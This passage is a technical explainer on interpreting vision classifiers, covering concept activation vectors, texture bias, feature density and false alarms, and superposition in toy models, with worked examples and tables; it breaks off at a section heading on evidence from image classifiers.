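A network can represent stripes as a direction in its activation space without having a neuron for them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for finding such a direction and testing whether the network's predictions of a class depend on it.

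To find the direction for stripes, a researcher collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier on these activations to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped images. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 images from a search engine.

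The next step is to measure how the network's score for "zebra" changes in that direction. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's activations for image *x*, and *h* is the zebra score as a function of those activations, the sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient, ∇*h*, lists how quickly the zebra score rises as each activation increases. Its dot product with *v* is how quickly the score rises as the activations move in the stripe direction. For example, in a layer with two activations, if *v* is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. A step of 0.1 in the stripe direction would raise the zebra score by about 0.1.

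The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. If 90 out of 100 have one, the score is 0.9.

Two sets of random images would also produce a direction, but a meaningless one. This is a real risk because the method treats every activation at every position as a separate dimension. For mixed3b, *v* would have 28 × 28 × 480 = 376,320 components, far too many to determine from a few dozen photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and accepted a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5.

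Tests of TCAV on InceptionV1 and a successor, Inception V3, confirmed that stripes matter for zebras and red matters for fire engines. *FastCAV* (2025) introduces a faster way to find the directions TCAV uses. Its zebra tests used polka dots, stripes and zigzags, and stripes influenced the zebra class under both the new method and the older one.

The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept that slightly raises the zebra score in every photograph gets a perfect 1. It also doesn't measure density, because a positive sensitivity means that adding more of the stripe direction would raise the zebra score, whether or not the photograph already activates it.

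The direction also depends on what the example photographs have in common. Kim and colleagues learned a direction from photographs of CEOs and used it to rank images of stripes. The three best matches were pinstripes, probably because CEOs often wear suits and ties. Similarly, a stripe direction learned mostly from photographs of animals might partly represent fur. One remedy is to replace the random photographs with related ones, such as dotted and meshed textures, so that the direction reflects what is specific to stripes.

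### How much classifiers rely on texture

Stripes are useful to a classifier partly because a small patch of coat can be enough to identify an animal. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) measured how much networks rely on texture compared with shape. It defined a texture as a region with the same statistical properties throughout. By this definition, the stripes on a tiger's flank are a texture, but the tiger's outline is not.

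The experiment used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The table gives the shares of answers that matched the shape and the texture, counting only answers that matched one of them.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
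| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In another test, a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they were arranged, had the correct ImageNet class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of images. The figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 92.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues then made a version of ImageNet in which each image kept its shapes but took on the style of a randomly chosen painting. On these images, the small-patch network's accuracy fell to 10.0%. When they trained a ResNet-50 on them, its share of shape-based answers rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture can therefore rely mainly on texture or mainly on shape, depending on its training images. The altered dataset has as many tigers as the original, but a tiger-stripe feature would be of little use there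 because a tiger's coat might look like brushstrokes.

The networks in the table date from 2012 to 2015, so the percentages may not be typical of newer classifiers. Researchers have also looked for ways to reduce texture bias without changing the images. For example, *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) spaces out the positions that max pooling compares.

A network that relies on texture doesn't necessarily group textures the way people do. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They used 5,640 photographs of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as striped, bumpy and woven.

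They summarised each photograph with a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions. For channels *i* and *j*, the entry is

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₘ *F*ᵢₘ*F*ⱼₘ

where *F*ᵢₘ is the activation of channel *i* at position *m*. Suppose one channel gives the stripe score from earlier and another gives the orange score. Four positions on a tiger, each with scores of (1, 1), give an entry of 4. Two positions on a zebra and two on a ginger cat give only 0.4, although both channels are active in the image. The entry therefore measures the same conjunction as the tiger-stripe detector, but adds it up over the whole picture and discards where it occurred.

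de Paolis and colleagues grouped the photographs into 47 clusters by the similarity of their Gram matrices and compared the clusters with the human classes. A perfect match would have given about 5.5 bits of information about the classes. The best layer of any network gave about 2.7, or roughly half. Deeper layers generally did better. Some of the shortfall may come from the method, because a photograph can be both striped and woven but counts as only one of them. The activations may also contain information about texture that Gram matrices or this kind of clustering fail to pick up.

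Networks that better matched human and monkey vision on other tests, mostly of object recognition, did no better at grouping textures. But with 12 networks, only a correlation stronger than about 0.58 would be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship.

### A "tiger" without stripes

Even when researchers find a rare feature, they can give it the wrong name. Daujotas (2024), in *Case Study*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that CLIP uses to summarise whole images. About a quarter of its 81,920 latents never fired, and about 60 were active on an average image. The average working latent was therefore active on roughly 0.1% of images, about as often as tigers appear in ImageNet.

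Daujotas also fed altered versions of these vectors to an image generator to see how changing the latents would change the picture. One demonstration labelled a big cat "tiger". A reader pointed out that it was really a leopard, because the generated cats never had stripes. They were either spotted or entirely black, as some leopards are.

The wrong name would also spoil any comparison between density and occurrence rate. Someone who mistook this for a tiger feature would count its activations on leopards as false alarms and conclude that it missed most tigers.

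Mistakes like this are likely when there are tens of thousands of latents to name. In an earlier post, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024), Daujotas had the language model Gemini name each latent from some of the images that activated it most strongly and a generated picture of its effect. A person then checked a random sample of 200 names and rated 63% good or great. A more direct check for a latent called "tiger" would be to run photographs of tigers and leopards through the network and compare how often each group activates it.

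## How frequency in the images determines how often a detector fires

A tiger detector's hit rate is the share of tiger photographs that activate it, and its false-alarm rate is the share of photographs without tigers that activate it. These two rates and the occurrence rate determine the detector's density.

### Density from three numbers

If *p* is the occurrence rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

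density = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term is the share of images that contain the property and activate the detector. The second is the share that lack the property but activate the detector. The formula also works for positions, as long as all three rates use the same unit.

Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. The table shows how it behaves on 100,000 images when the property is common and when it is rare.

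| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the property | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correct firings | 45,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 500 | 999 |
| Density | 0.455 | 0.011 |
| Share of firings that are correct | 99% | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. When it fires for the rare property, it is usually wrong, because 99,900 images lack the property and the detector fires on 1% of them. That is about ten times the number of images that have the property.

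Most of a rare feature's firings can therefore be false alarms, and its measured density can't fall much below the false-alarm rate. If the property were ten times rarer, the density would fall only from 0.0109 to 0.0101.

In principle, we can calculate the occurrence rate from the density with *p* = (density − *f*)/(*h* − *f*). But for rare properties, the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. With a density of 0.0109, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 gives an occurrence rate of 0.001, while a false-alarm rate of 0.009 gives more than twice that.

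Density is more useful as an upper limit on *p*, the fraction of images with the property. Correct firings can't outnumber all firings, so *p* is at most density/*h*, where *h* is the hit rate. With a density of 0.011 and a hit rate of 0.9, the property occurs in at most about 1.2% of images, and possibly far fewer. With the same density and a hit rate of 0.05, it could occur in up to 22%.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* uses the standard names, recall for the hit rate and precision for the share of firings that are correct. Some papers swap them. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat the property as a predictor of the neuron's activation, so their "recall" is the share of firings that are correct.

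Some measures of a detector's quality don't depend on the occurrence rate. One is informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.89 in both columns of the table. The precision–recall curve is a better choice for rare properties. It plots the share of firings that are correct against the hit rate at every threshold. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) scores visual latents by the area under this curve, because testing one class against all the others gives far more negative than positive examples.

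### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more real cases. For example, raising it might lower the hit rate from 0.9 to 0.6 and the false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.0005.

| Threshold | Density, *p* = 0.5 | Correct | Density, *p* = 0.001 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.455 | 99% | 0.0109 | 8% |
| Higher | 0.300 | 99.9% | 0.0011 | 55% |

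For the rare property, the change loses 30 correct firings per 100,000 images and avoids about 950 false alarms. For the common one, it loses 15,000 correct firings and avoids only 475 false alarms, so the best threshold depends on how common the property is. The rare feature's new density is close to its true occurrence rate of 0.001, but only because the misses and the remaining false alarms nearly cancel out.

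Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a similar trade-off in AlexNet. One unit looked like a monarch butterfly detector, since 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed monarchs. They tested it on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, of which 1,241 (0.17%) were monarchs.

| Threshold | Monarchs caught | Images that activate the unit | Density | Correct |
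|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 94% | About 120,000 | 17% | 1% |
| Top 60 images | 5% | 60 | 0.008% | 98% |

At a threshold of zero, the unit fires about 100 times as often as monarchs appear, but at the stricter threshold it fires only about a twentieth as often as they appear.

Gale and colleagues also tested 25 channels in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer that Zhou and colleagues' Network Dissection method had labelled as bus detectors. Of the 100,000 test images, 300 were of buses. At a threshold of zero, each channel was active on at least 97% of the bus images, but also on 72% to 97% of the other images. At Network Dissection's threshold, they were active at only 0.5% of positions.

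Some of the butterfly unit's firings may count as false alarms only because the unit is mislabelled, like the leopard latent labelled "tiger". Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly unit responds to an unknown property that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

A unit's best label can also change with the threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe one unit that responds to horses and another that responds to paintings, but at a loose threshold the best label for both was "brown". *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that lowering the threshold changed the kinds of label that 100 randomly chosen units received. It attributes this to neurons recognising different concepts at different levels of activation.

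### The same detector on different images

A feature's density, or how often it fires, depends on the dataset as well as the feature. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 dog classes in ImageNet. If these classes are of average size, a general dog feature should fire on more than a tenth of the images.

Dogs are much less common in some other collections. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares two labelled datasets that researchers use to interpret neurons, Pascal and ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12.0% of images in Pascal but only 0.5% in ADE20k.

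The next table uses the original hit rate of 0.9 and false-alarm rate of 0.01 for these datasets. It also includes a tiger detector on ImageNet, where about 0.12% of images show tigers, and on an invented collection where 10% do.

| Property and dataset | Occurrence rate | Density | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, ImageNet | 11.8% | 11.5% | 92% |
| Dogs, Pascal | 12.0% | 11.7% | 92% |
| Dogs, ADE20k | 0.5% | 1.4% | 31% |
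| Tigers, ImageNet | 0.12% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Tigers, invented collection | 10% | 9.9% | 91% |

The tiger detector fires about nine times as often on the invented collection as on ImageNet, although the network is the same. Dogs are 24 times as common in Pascal as in ADE20k, but the dog detector fires only about eight times as often on Pascal, because most of its firings on ADE20k are false alarms.

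The hit and false-alarm rates also vary between datasets. If the other 90% of the invented collection were leopards and jaguars, the false-alarm rate might be 0.2 instead of 0.01. The density would then be 0.27, and a third of the firings would be correct.

The hit rate can also change between image collections. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtle photographs show a beach and 15% were taken underwater. A detector that relied partly on sand would catch most of these turtles but might miss many in a collection of diving photographs.

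Test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples can therefore be misleading. On 500 photographs of tigers and 500 of other things, the detector in the table would be right 99% of the time it fired, compared with 10% on ImageNet.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a neuron in a language model that seemed to detect the titles of research papers almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the hit rate and the share of correct firings, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.) But fewer than half of the neuron's activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are easy to overlook when most of the negative examples are ordinary text.

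### Whether rare features have lower hit rates

The examples so far use the same hit rate for rare and common properties, but a network may be worse at recognising things it has seldom seen. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a classifier that learned from 90 images of trucks and 400 of every other class. It was usually right when it predicted "truck", but it missed most trucks and often called them cars. As a result, it predicted "truck" less often than trucks occurred and "car" more often than cars did. These are a classifier's final answers, and internal features may behave differently.

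The most direct measurements for internal features come from language models, and they conflict. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts that activated a latent and checked whether the latent still fired. In their largest autoencoder, latents with densities between 0.5% and 5% fired again 58.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for those with densities of at least 50%.

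This is partly because these autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input. Rare latents are often barely strong enough to be kept, so a small change in wording can mean they are dropped. Some autoencoders for vision models work the same way, so they may have the same problem.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found almost no relationship between density and hit rate. They had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activated each latent, then counted how many activated it. Across 2,061 latents, the correlation between hit rate and density was −0.06. Their autoencoder gives each latent its own threshold, so latents don't compete for a fixed number of places. They also excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens (words or parts of words), so they could have missed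 a drop in hit rate among the rarest latents.

Even latents that look easy to interpret can miss many relevant inputs. Of the 1,347 that scored highly for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts. So a latent can have a low density because it often misses its property, even if the property is fairly common.

### When the datasets differ

The density of a latent depends on three datasets. The network's training data affects which features the network learns, and the autoencoder's training data affects which of those features get their own latents. The data on which researchers count activations affects how often each latent fires.

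Changing a network's training data can change its features. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to recognise places and trained it further on ImageNet, several units turned into dog detectors. In contrast, switching the images used to count how often a dog detector fires from ADE20k to Pascal would make it fire more often without changing what it detects.

These collections often differ in studies of CLIP. CLIP learned from a large and varied collection of captioned images from the internet, but researchers often use ImageNet both to train the autoencoder and to count activations. The densities then describe how CLIP responds to ImageNet, which contains many dogs, and may be quite different on the images CLIP learned from. If ImageNet has no images of something, a feature for it may never get a latent, because the autoencoder has no examples of it to reconstruct.

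Choosing which latents to study can add to the problem. Choi and Lim trained an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on CLIP's activations for ImageNet. They kept only 3,103, discarding those that never fired strongly on ImageNet and those that were too active on average. This was a sensible way to remove latents without a clear meaning, but it could also remove a latent for something that CLIP represents well but that rarely appears in ImageNet.

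In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested how well latents trained on ImageNet work on other images. They trained simple classifiers on the latents and compared them with classifiers trained on the original activations. For CLIP, using the latents raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 79.7% to 81.9%, but lowered it from 57.5% to 55.8% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes. Accuracy on the artistic images also fell for the other two networks they tested.

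A clearer case comes from language models. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studied a chat model with a known direction for refusing requests. An autoencoder trained on web text failed to represent this direction with a few interpretable latents, but one trained on chat data did better.

Even so, latents trained on ImageNet can be useful on other datasets. On six labelled datasets, Choi and Lim chose the best latent for each property and set its threshold using that dataset's training images. The average F1 score was 0.72. It was 0.83 for objects, but only 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for facial emotions. They attribute the lower scores to limits in what CLIP represents, so a better match between the datasets might not raise them.

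Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend interpreting a network with images similar to those it was trained on. When they labelled 123 neurons in a scene classifier using ADE20k and again using Pascal, 60 received very different labels. One was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

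## How density decides whether features share neurons

If there are more useful features than a layer has dimensions, the network must either leave some out or store them in superposition. Overlapping features cause errors mainly when they are active at the same time, which rarely happens if they are sparse. Density therefore affects whether a feature gets a dimension to itself, shares one or is left out.

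Superposition could explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes one in a vision transformer that is strongly active for both circles and squares but mostly inactive for an image of only a triangle. The paper presents this as strong evidence of superposition, but the neuron might instead respond to something that circles and squares have in common.

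Such questions are hard to settle in a real classifier because nobody has a list of its features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that we can't measure superposition exactly without one. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the features and training very small networks, or toy models, to store them.

### A network with known features

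The input to the toy model is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S* and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so each feature has density *p* = 1 − *S*. The numbers stand for the activations of an imagined large layer that has a separate neuron for everything, such as a Gabor filter or a floppy ear. The network compresses them into a hidden layer of *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover them:

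*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of *h* with that feature's column, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the average of

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. It sets how heavily an error counts when it occurs, so a rare feature still contributes less to the total loss than a common one of equal importance.

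Without the ReLU, and with a simpler distribution of inputs, the loss behaves roughly like

Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where the second sum covers every pair of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. The second is interference. If two directions have a dot product of 0.3, a feature with activation 1 adds 0.3 to the output for the other, even if the other is absent. In this linear version, the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs the interference once the dimensions are full.

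The ReLU makes some interference harmless. If the dot product is −0.3, the absent feature's output would be −0.3, but the ReLU changes it to the correct value, 0. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it weakens the output when the feature is present. These corrections work best when only one feature is active. If features are independent, a given pair is active together with probability *p*², which falls much faster than *p* as features become sparser.

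### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and a single hidden number. Let their densities be *p*₁ and *p*₂. The network could store feature 1 alone and always guess the average value of feature 2, which is *p*₂/2. The cost is then the variance of feature 2 times its importance. The average of *x*₂² is *p*₂/3, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Subtracting the square of the mean gives

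cost of dropping feature 2 = *I*₂(*p*₂/3 − *p*₂²/4)

Alternatively, the network could store the features in opposite directions, with *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and no bias. A positive *h* indicates feature 1, and a negative *h* indicates feature 2.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h* | Output for feature 1 | Output for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

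The outputs are exact unless both features are active. In the last row, both are too low by 0.5, the smaller of the two inputs. The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/6, and both features are active with probability *p*₁*p*₂, so

cost of sharing = *p*₁*p*₂(*I*₁ + *I*₂)/6

If two features have equal importance and the same density *p*, sharing a neuron adds *p*²/3 to the loss and dropping one feature adds *p*/3 − *p*²/4, both multiplied by the importance. Sharing gives the lower loss when *p* is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

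The exact density threshold depends on the details of the model. Shi and colleagues analyze a version in which each feature is either 0 or 1 and the network outputs 0 for a dropped feature. In that version, sharing neurons is better when the density is below 1/2. If the network output the dropped feature's mean instead, the threshold would be 1/3.

Training can also find other arrangements. In a comment published with the toy-model paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the two-feature case without biases. When both features are dense and important, the best solution can be to store them in the same direction with weights of about 1/√2, so that each output is the average of the two inputs. With equal importance and density, the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as when one feature is dropped, so this arrangement doesn't change the 4/7 threshold. Weights between these patterns might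 shift the threshold somewhat.

A related toy model reviewed by Shi and colleagues gives a similar answer in terms of kurtosis, the measure that Olshausen and Field used for their edge patterns. Features in the model can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Below that, each feature either has a dimension to itself or isn't represented. A feature that is zero with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise random between −1 and 1, has a kurtosis of 9/(5*p*), which is above 3 when *p* is below 0.6. The edge patterns had a kurtosis of 20, which would be well above the threshold for sharing.

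### Which features a rare one can share with

Suppose feature 2 is about as rare as tigers are in ImageNet, with a density of 0.001, and has an importance of 1.

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Drop the rare feature | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Share with a feature of density 0.001 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share with a feature of density 0.5 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Share with a feature of density 0.5 that is ten times as important | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

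If the rare feature shares a neuron with another rare feature, this adds a thousandth as much loss as dropping it would. Sharing with the common feature adds half as much loss as dropping the rare feature, but if the common feature is ten times as important, dropping the rare feature adds less loss than sharing.

The density of the rare feature hardly affects this choice. Both costs are roughly proportional to *p*₂, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

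cost of sharing / cost of dropping ≈ *p*₁(*I*₁ + *I*₂)/(2*I*₂)

Making a feature ten times rarer reduces the damage it does to its partner to a tenth, but it also reduces the benefit of storing the feature to a tenth. So whether the two should share a neuron depends on how dense and how important the partner is. With a partner of density 0.5, sharing is worthwhile only if the partner is less than three times as important as the rare feature.

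These densities must be measured over whatever the activation vector describes. In a convolutional layer, each position has its own vector, so a tiger in one corner doesn't interfere with an edge in another. The edge detector in the earlier example fired at 0.1% of positions but in 96% of images. If it and a tiger-stripe feature were equally important, making them share neurons would do about 0.1% as much harm as dropping the stripes in a vector for one position, but 96% as much in a single vector for the whole image. Edges may therefore share neurons well in early layers but poorly in a vision transformer's class token.

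### The phase diagram

To see what training does in practice, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension. They varied the density of both features from 1 to 0.01. They kept one feature's importance at 1 and varied the other's from 0.1 to 10. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

The result is a phase diagram with three regions, in which the second feature is not stored, shares the dimension with the first, or occupies it alone. When features were dense, networks stored only the more important one. As density fell, the two features shared the dimension across a wider range of importances. The boundaries between regions were mostly sharp and broadly matched a calculation that compared the losses of the three options.

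From the formulas above, sharing a neuron gives a lower loss than dropping the less important feature when both features have density *p* and the ratio of their importances is below 2/*p* − 5/2. This range widens as *p* falls.

| Density of both features | Sharing wins if the importance ratio is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 197.5 |

At a density of 0.1, the range already covers every importance in the experiment.

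With more features, sharing increases gradually as density falls. In a network with two dimensions and five features of different importance, the two most important features each got their own dimension when all five were always active. At a density of 0.2, the top four formed two opposite pairs, and the fifth was not stored. At 0.1, the network stored all five.

Recent experiments with larger toy models show the same pattern. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that networks dropped most features at densities of 0.3 or more, and represented all of them with negligible interference at 0.02 or less. The 0.3 figure is well below 4/7, probably because more features were competing for space. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a network with eight dimensions was given 32 features of density 0.05 and stored 22 of them well. It dropped the ten least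 important, so even fairly sparse features aren't always stored.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 hidden dimensions on 400 equally important features. They estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of the columns of *W*, since a stored feature's column has a length of about 1 and a dropped one's is close to 0. Dividing 30 by this number gives the dimensions per feature. As density fell, this ratio stayed at 1/2 over a wide range because the features stayed in opposite pairs.

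*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that this average was designed for features of equal importance, and wasn't meant as a general measure of superposition. A second measure applies to single features:

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is the column for feature *i*, scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has *D* = 1. A feature in an opposite pair has *D* = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. When the researchers plotted *D* for every feature, the values clustered at a few fractions, each of which matched a geometric shape.

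| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The triangle shows why such arrangements need sparse features. Its three directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference with the other two and the output is exact. But if all three are equally active, their vectors add to zero, so the hidden layer is the same as when none are active.

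The researchers thought these shapes were almost too elegant to be true and suspected that they were partly a quirk of the toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that features in toy models fall into such structures once they use up the available capacity. This explains the shapes but doesn't show whether they occur in image classifiers.

### The pentagon experiment

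In these experiments every feature had the same density. To find out what happens when one feature is rarer or more common than the rest, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features and two dimensions. When all five features had a density of 0.05, they formed a regular pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbours. The researchers then varied one feature's density and kept the other four at 0.05.

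The feature's neighbours moved away from it when it was denser and towards it when it was sparser. Once its density fell to roughly 0.02, about 2.5 times lower than that of the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly. The other four features formed two opposite pairs at right angles to each other, and the rare feature disappeared.

A feature's own rarity hardly mattered in the two-feature calculation, but it matters here because the pentagon harms the other four features even when the rare one is absent. Neighbours in a regular pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, so any active feature interferes with the two beside it. The negative biases that suppress this interference also weaken the correct outputs. If the network drops the fifth feature, the other four interfere only when both members of a pair are active. Keeping the fifth feature therefore harms the other four however rarely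 it fires, while the benefit of keeping it shrinks as it becomes rarer.

The change is abrupt because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the two curves cross. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the best result. A large classifier is usually trained only once, so it could contain arrangements that aren't optimal for the densities of its features.

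### When all the densities differ

Real features probably all have different densities. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gave each of five features its own density in a network with two dimensions. The networks never stored all five, and often stored only about three. The most important features tended to get dimensions of their own when they were also the densest, but when they were the sparsest, every stored feature shared a dimension with others. This fits the two-feature calculation, where sharing a dimension with a dense, important feature adds a lot of error.

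When all the features were equally important, the networks unexpectedly dropped the densest ones, and Jain had no explanation. A reader suggested that the bias might be predicting features that are nearly always present. The formula for the loss from dropping a feature supports this. At equal importance, dropping a feature that is always active adds 1/12 to the loss, while dropping one that is active on two thirds of inputs adds 1/9. Any feature with a density between 1/3 and 1 adds more loss when dropped than one that is always active, because its value is harder to guess. But this could explain the result only if the missing features were very dense. The study was also small and informal.

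Later work allows for unequal densities from the start. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives each feature its own probability of being active. It distinguishes partial superposition, where some features overlap and others are missing, from full superposition, where the network represents them all. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses 1,000 features whose frequencies fall in proportion to 1/rank, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the first. It notes that superposition is more favourable when features are sparser and closer to equally frequent. Adjusting weight decay, a training setting that normally penalises large weights, also changed the amount of superposition, so density isn't the only influence.

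### Features that occur together

The calculations so far assume that features are independent. If they aren't, we can replace *p*₁*p*₂ in the cost of sharing with *q*, the actual probability that both are active:

cost of sharing = *q*(*I*₁ + *I*₂)/6

Two features that never occur together can share a dimension without interfering with each other, even if both are common. Opposite edges never occur together, so Shang and colleagues' replacement for the ReLU can detect both with a single filter.

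By contrast, tiger stripes nearly always occur on fur. If they always did, *q* would equal the density of the stripes, and storing equally important stripe and fur features in opposite directions would be slightly worse than dropping the stripes. It would be better to pair the stripes with a feature such as a ship's hull, which hardly ever appears in a photograph of a tiger.

When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of mutually exclusive features, the two features in each pair ended up in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, the two merged into a single direction representing their sum. In an experiment with three such pairs in two dimensions, all three pairs merged at densities between about 0.25 and 0.5, and none did below about 0.05. Dense features that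 occur together may therefore merge into one, while sparser ones would stay separate.

This suggests that polysemantic neurons should often combine properties from different kinds of scene, and that a network may keep features apart within each kind. One network stored two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, where the features in each group were always active together. Their directions were nearly at right angles within each group but overlapped between the groups.

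Interference between related features can be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a version of the toy model on text, with one feature for each of 10,000 words. "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas" because the two words often appear together. This useful overlap was most prominent when the hidden layer was very small or training used weight decay. The evidence comes from language, but visual features such as fur, ears and eyes also tend to appear together, so an image classifier might store them in overlapping directions for the same reason.

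### From shared dimensions to shared neurons

The toy model's hidden layer has no ReLU, so we could rotate all the hidden directions together without changing the output. Its individual neurons therefore have no special meaning. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained the network to compute the absolute value of each input, which could now be negative. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. The network had 100 features and only 40 neurons.

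| Density of every feature | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 to 0.3 | Each responds to one feature |
| 0.1 | A few are slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number are highly polysemantic |
| 0.001 | All are highly polysemantic |

At intermediate densities, the most important features tended to have their own neurons, while less important features shared neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, but its weaker ones would come from a mix of features. This may be one reason why the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues tested looked very precise on its top 60 images but very imprecise at a threshold of zero.

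Networks don't always share neurons among features like this. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When trained on squared error, it handled only half of the features. When the researchers raised the errors to a higher power, which penalises large errors more heavily, it shared neurons among all the features. Image classifiers usually train on a different loss, based on the probability they give to the correct label, so we can't assume that thresholds calculated from squared error apply to them.

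### Evidence from image classifiers

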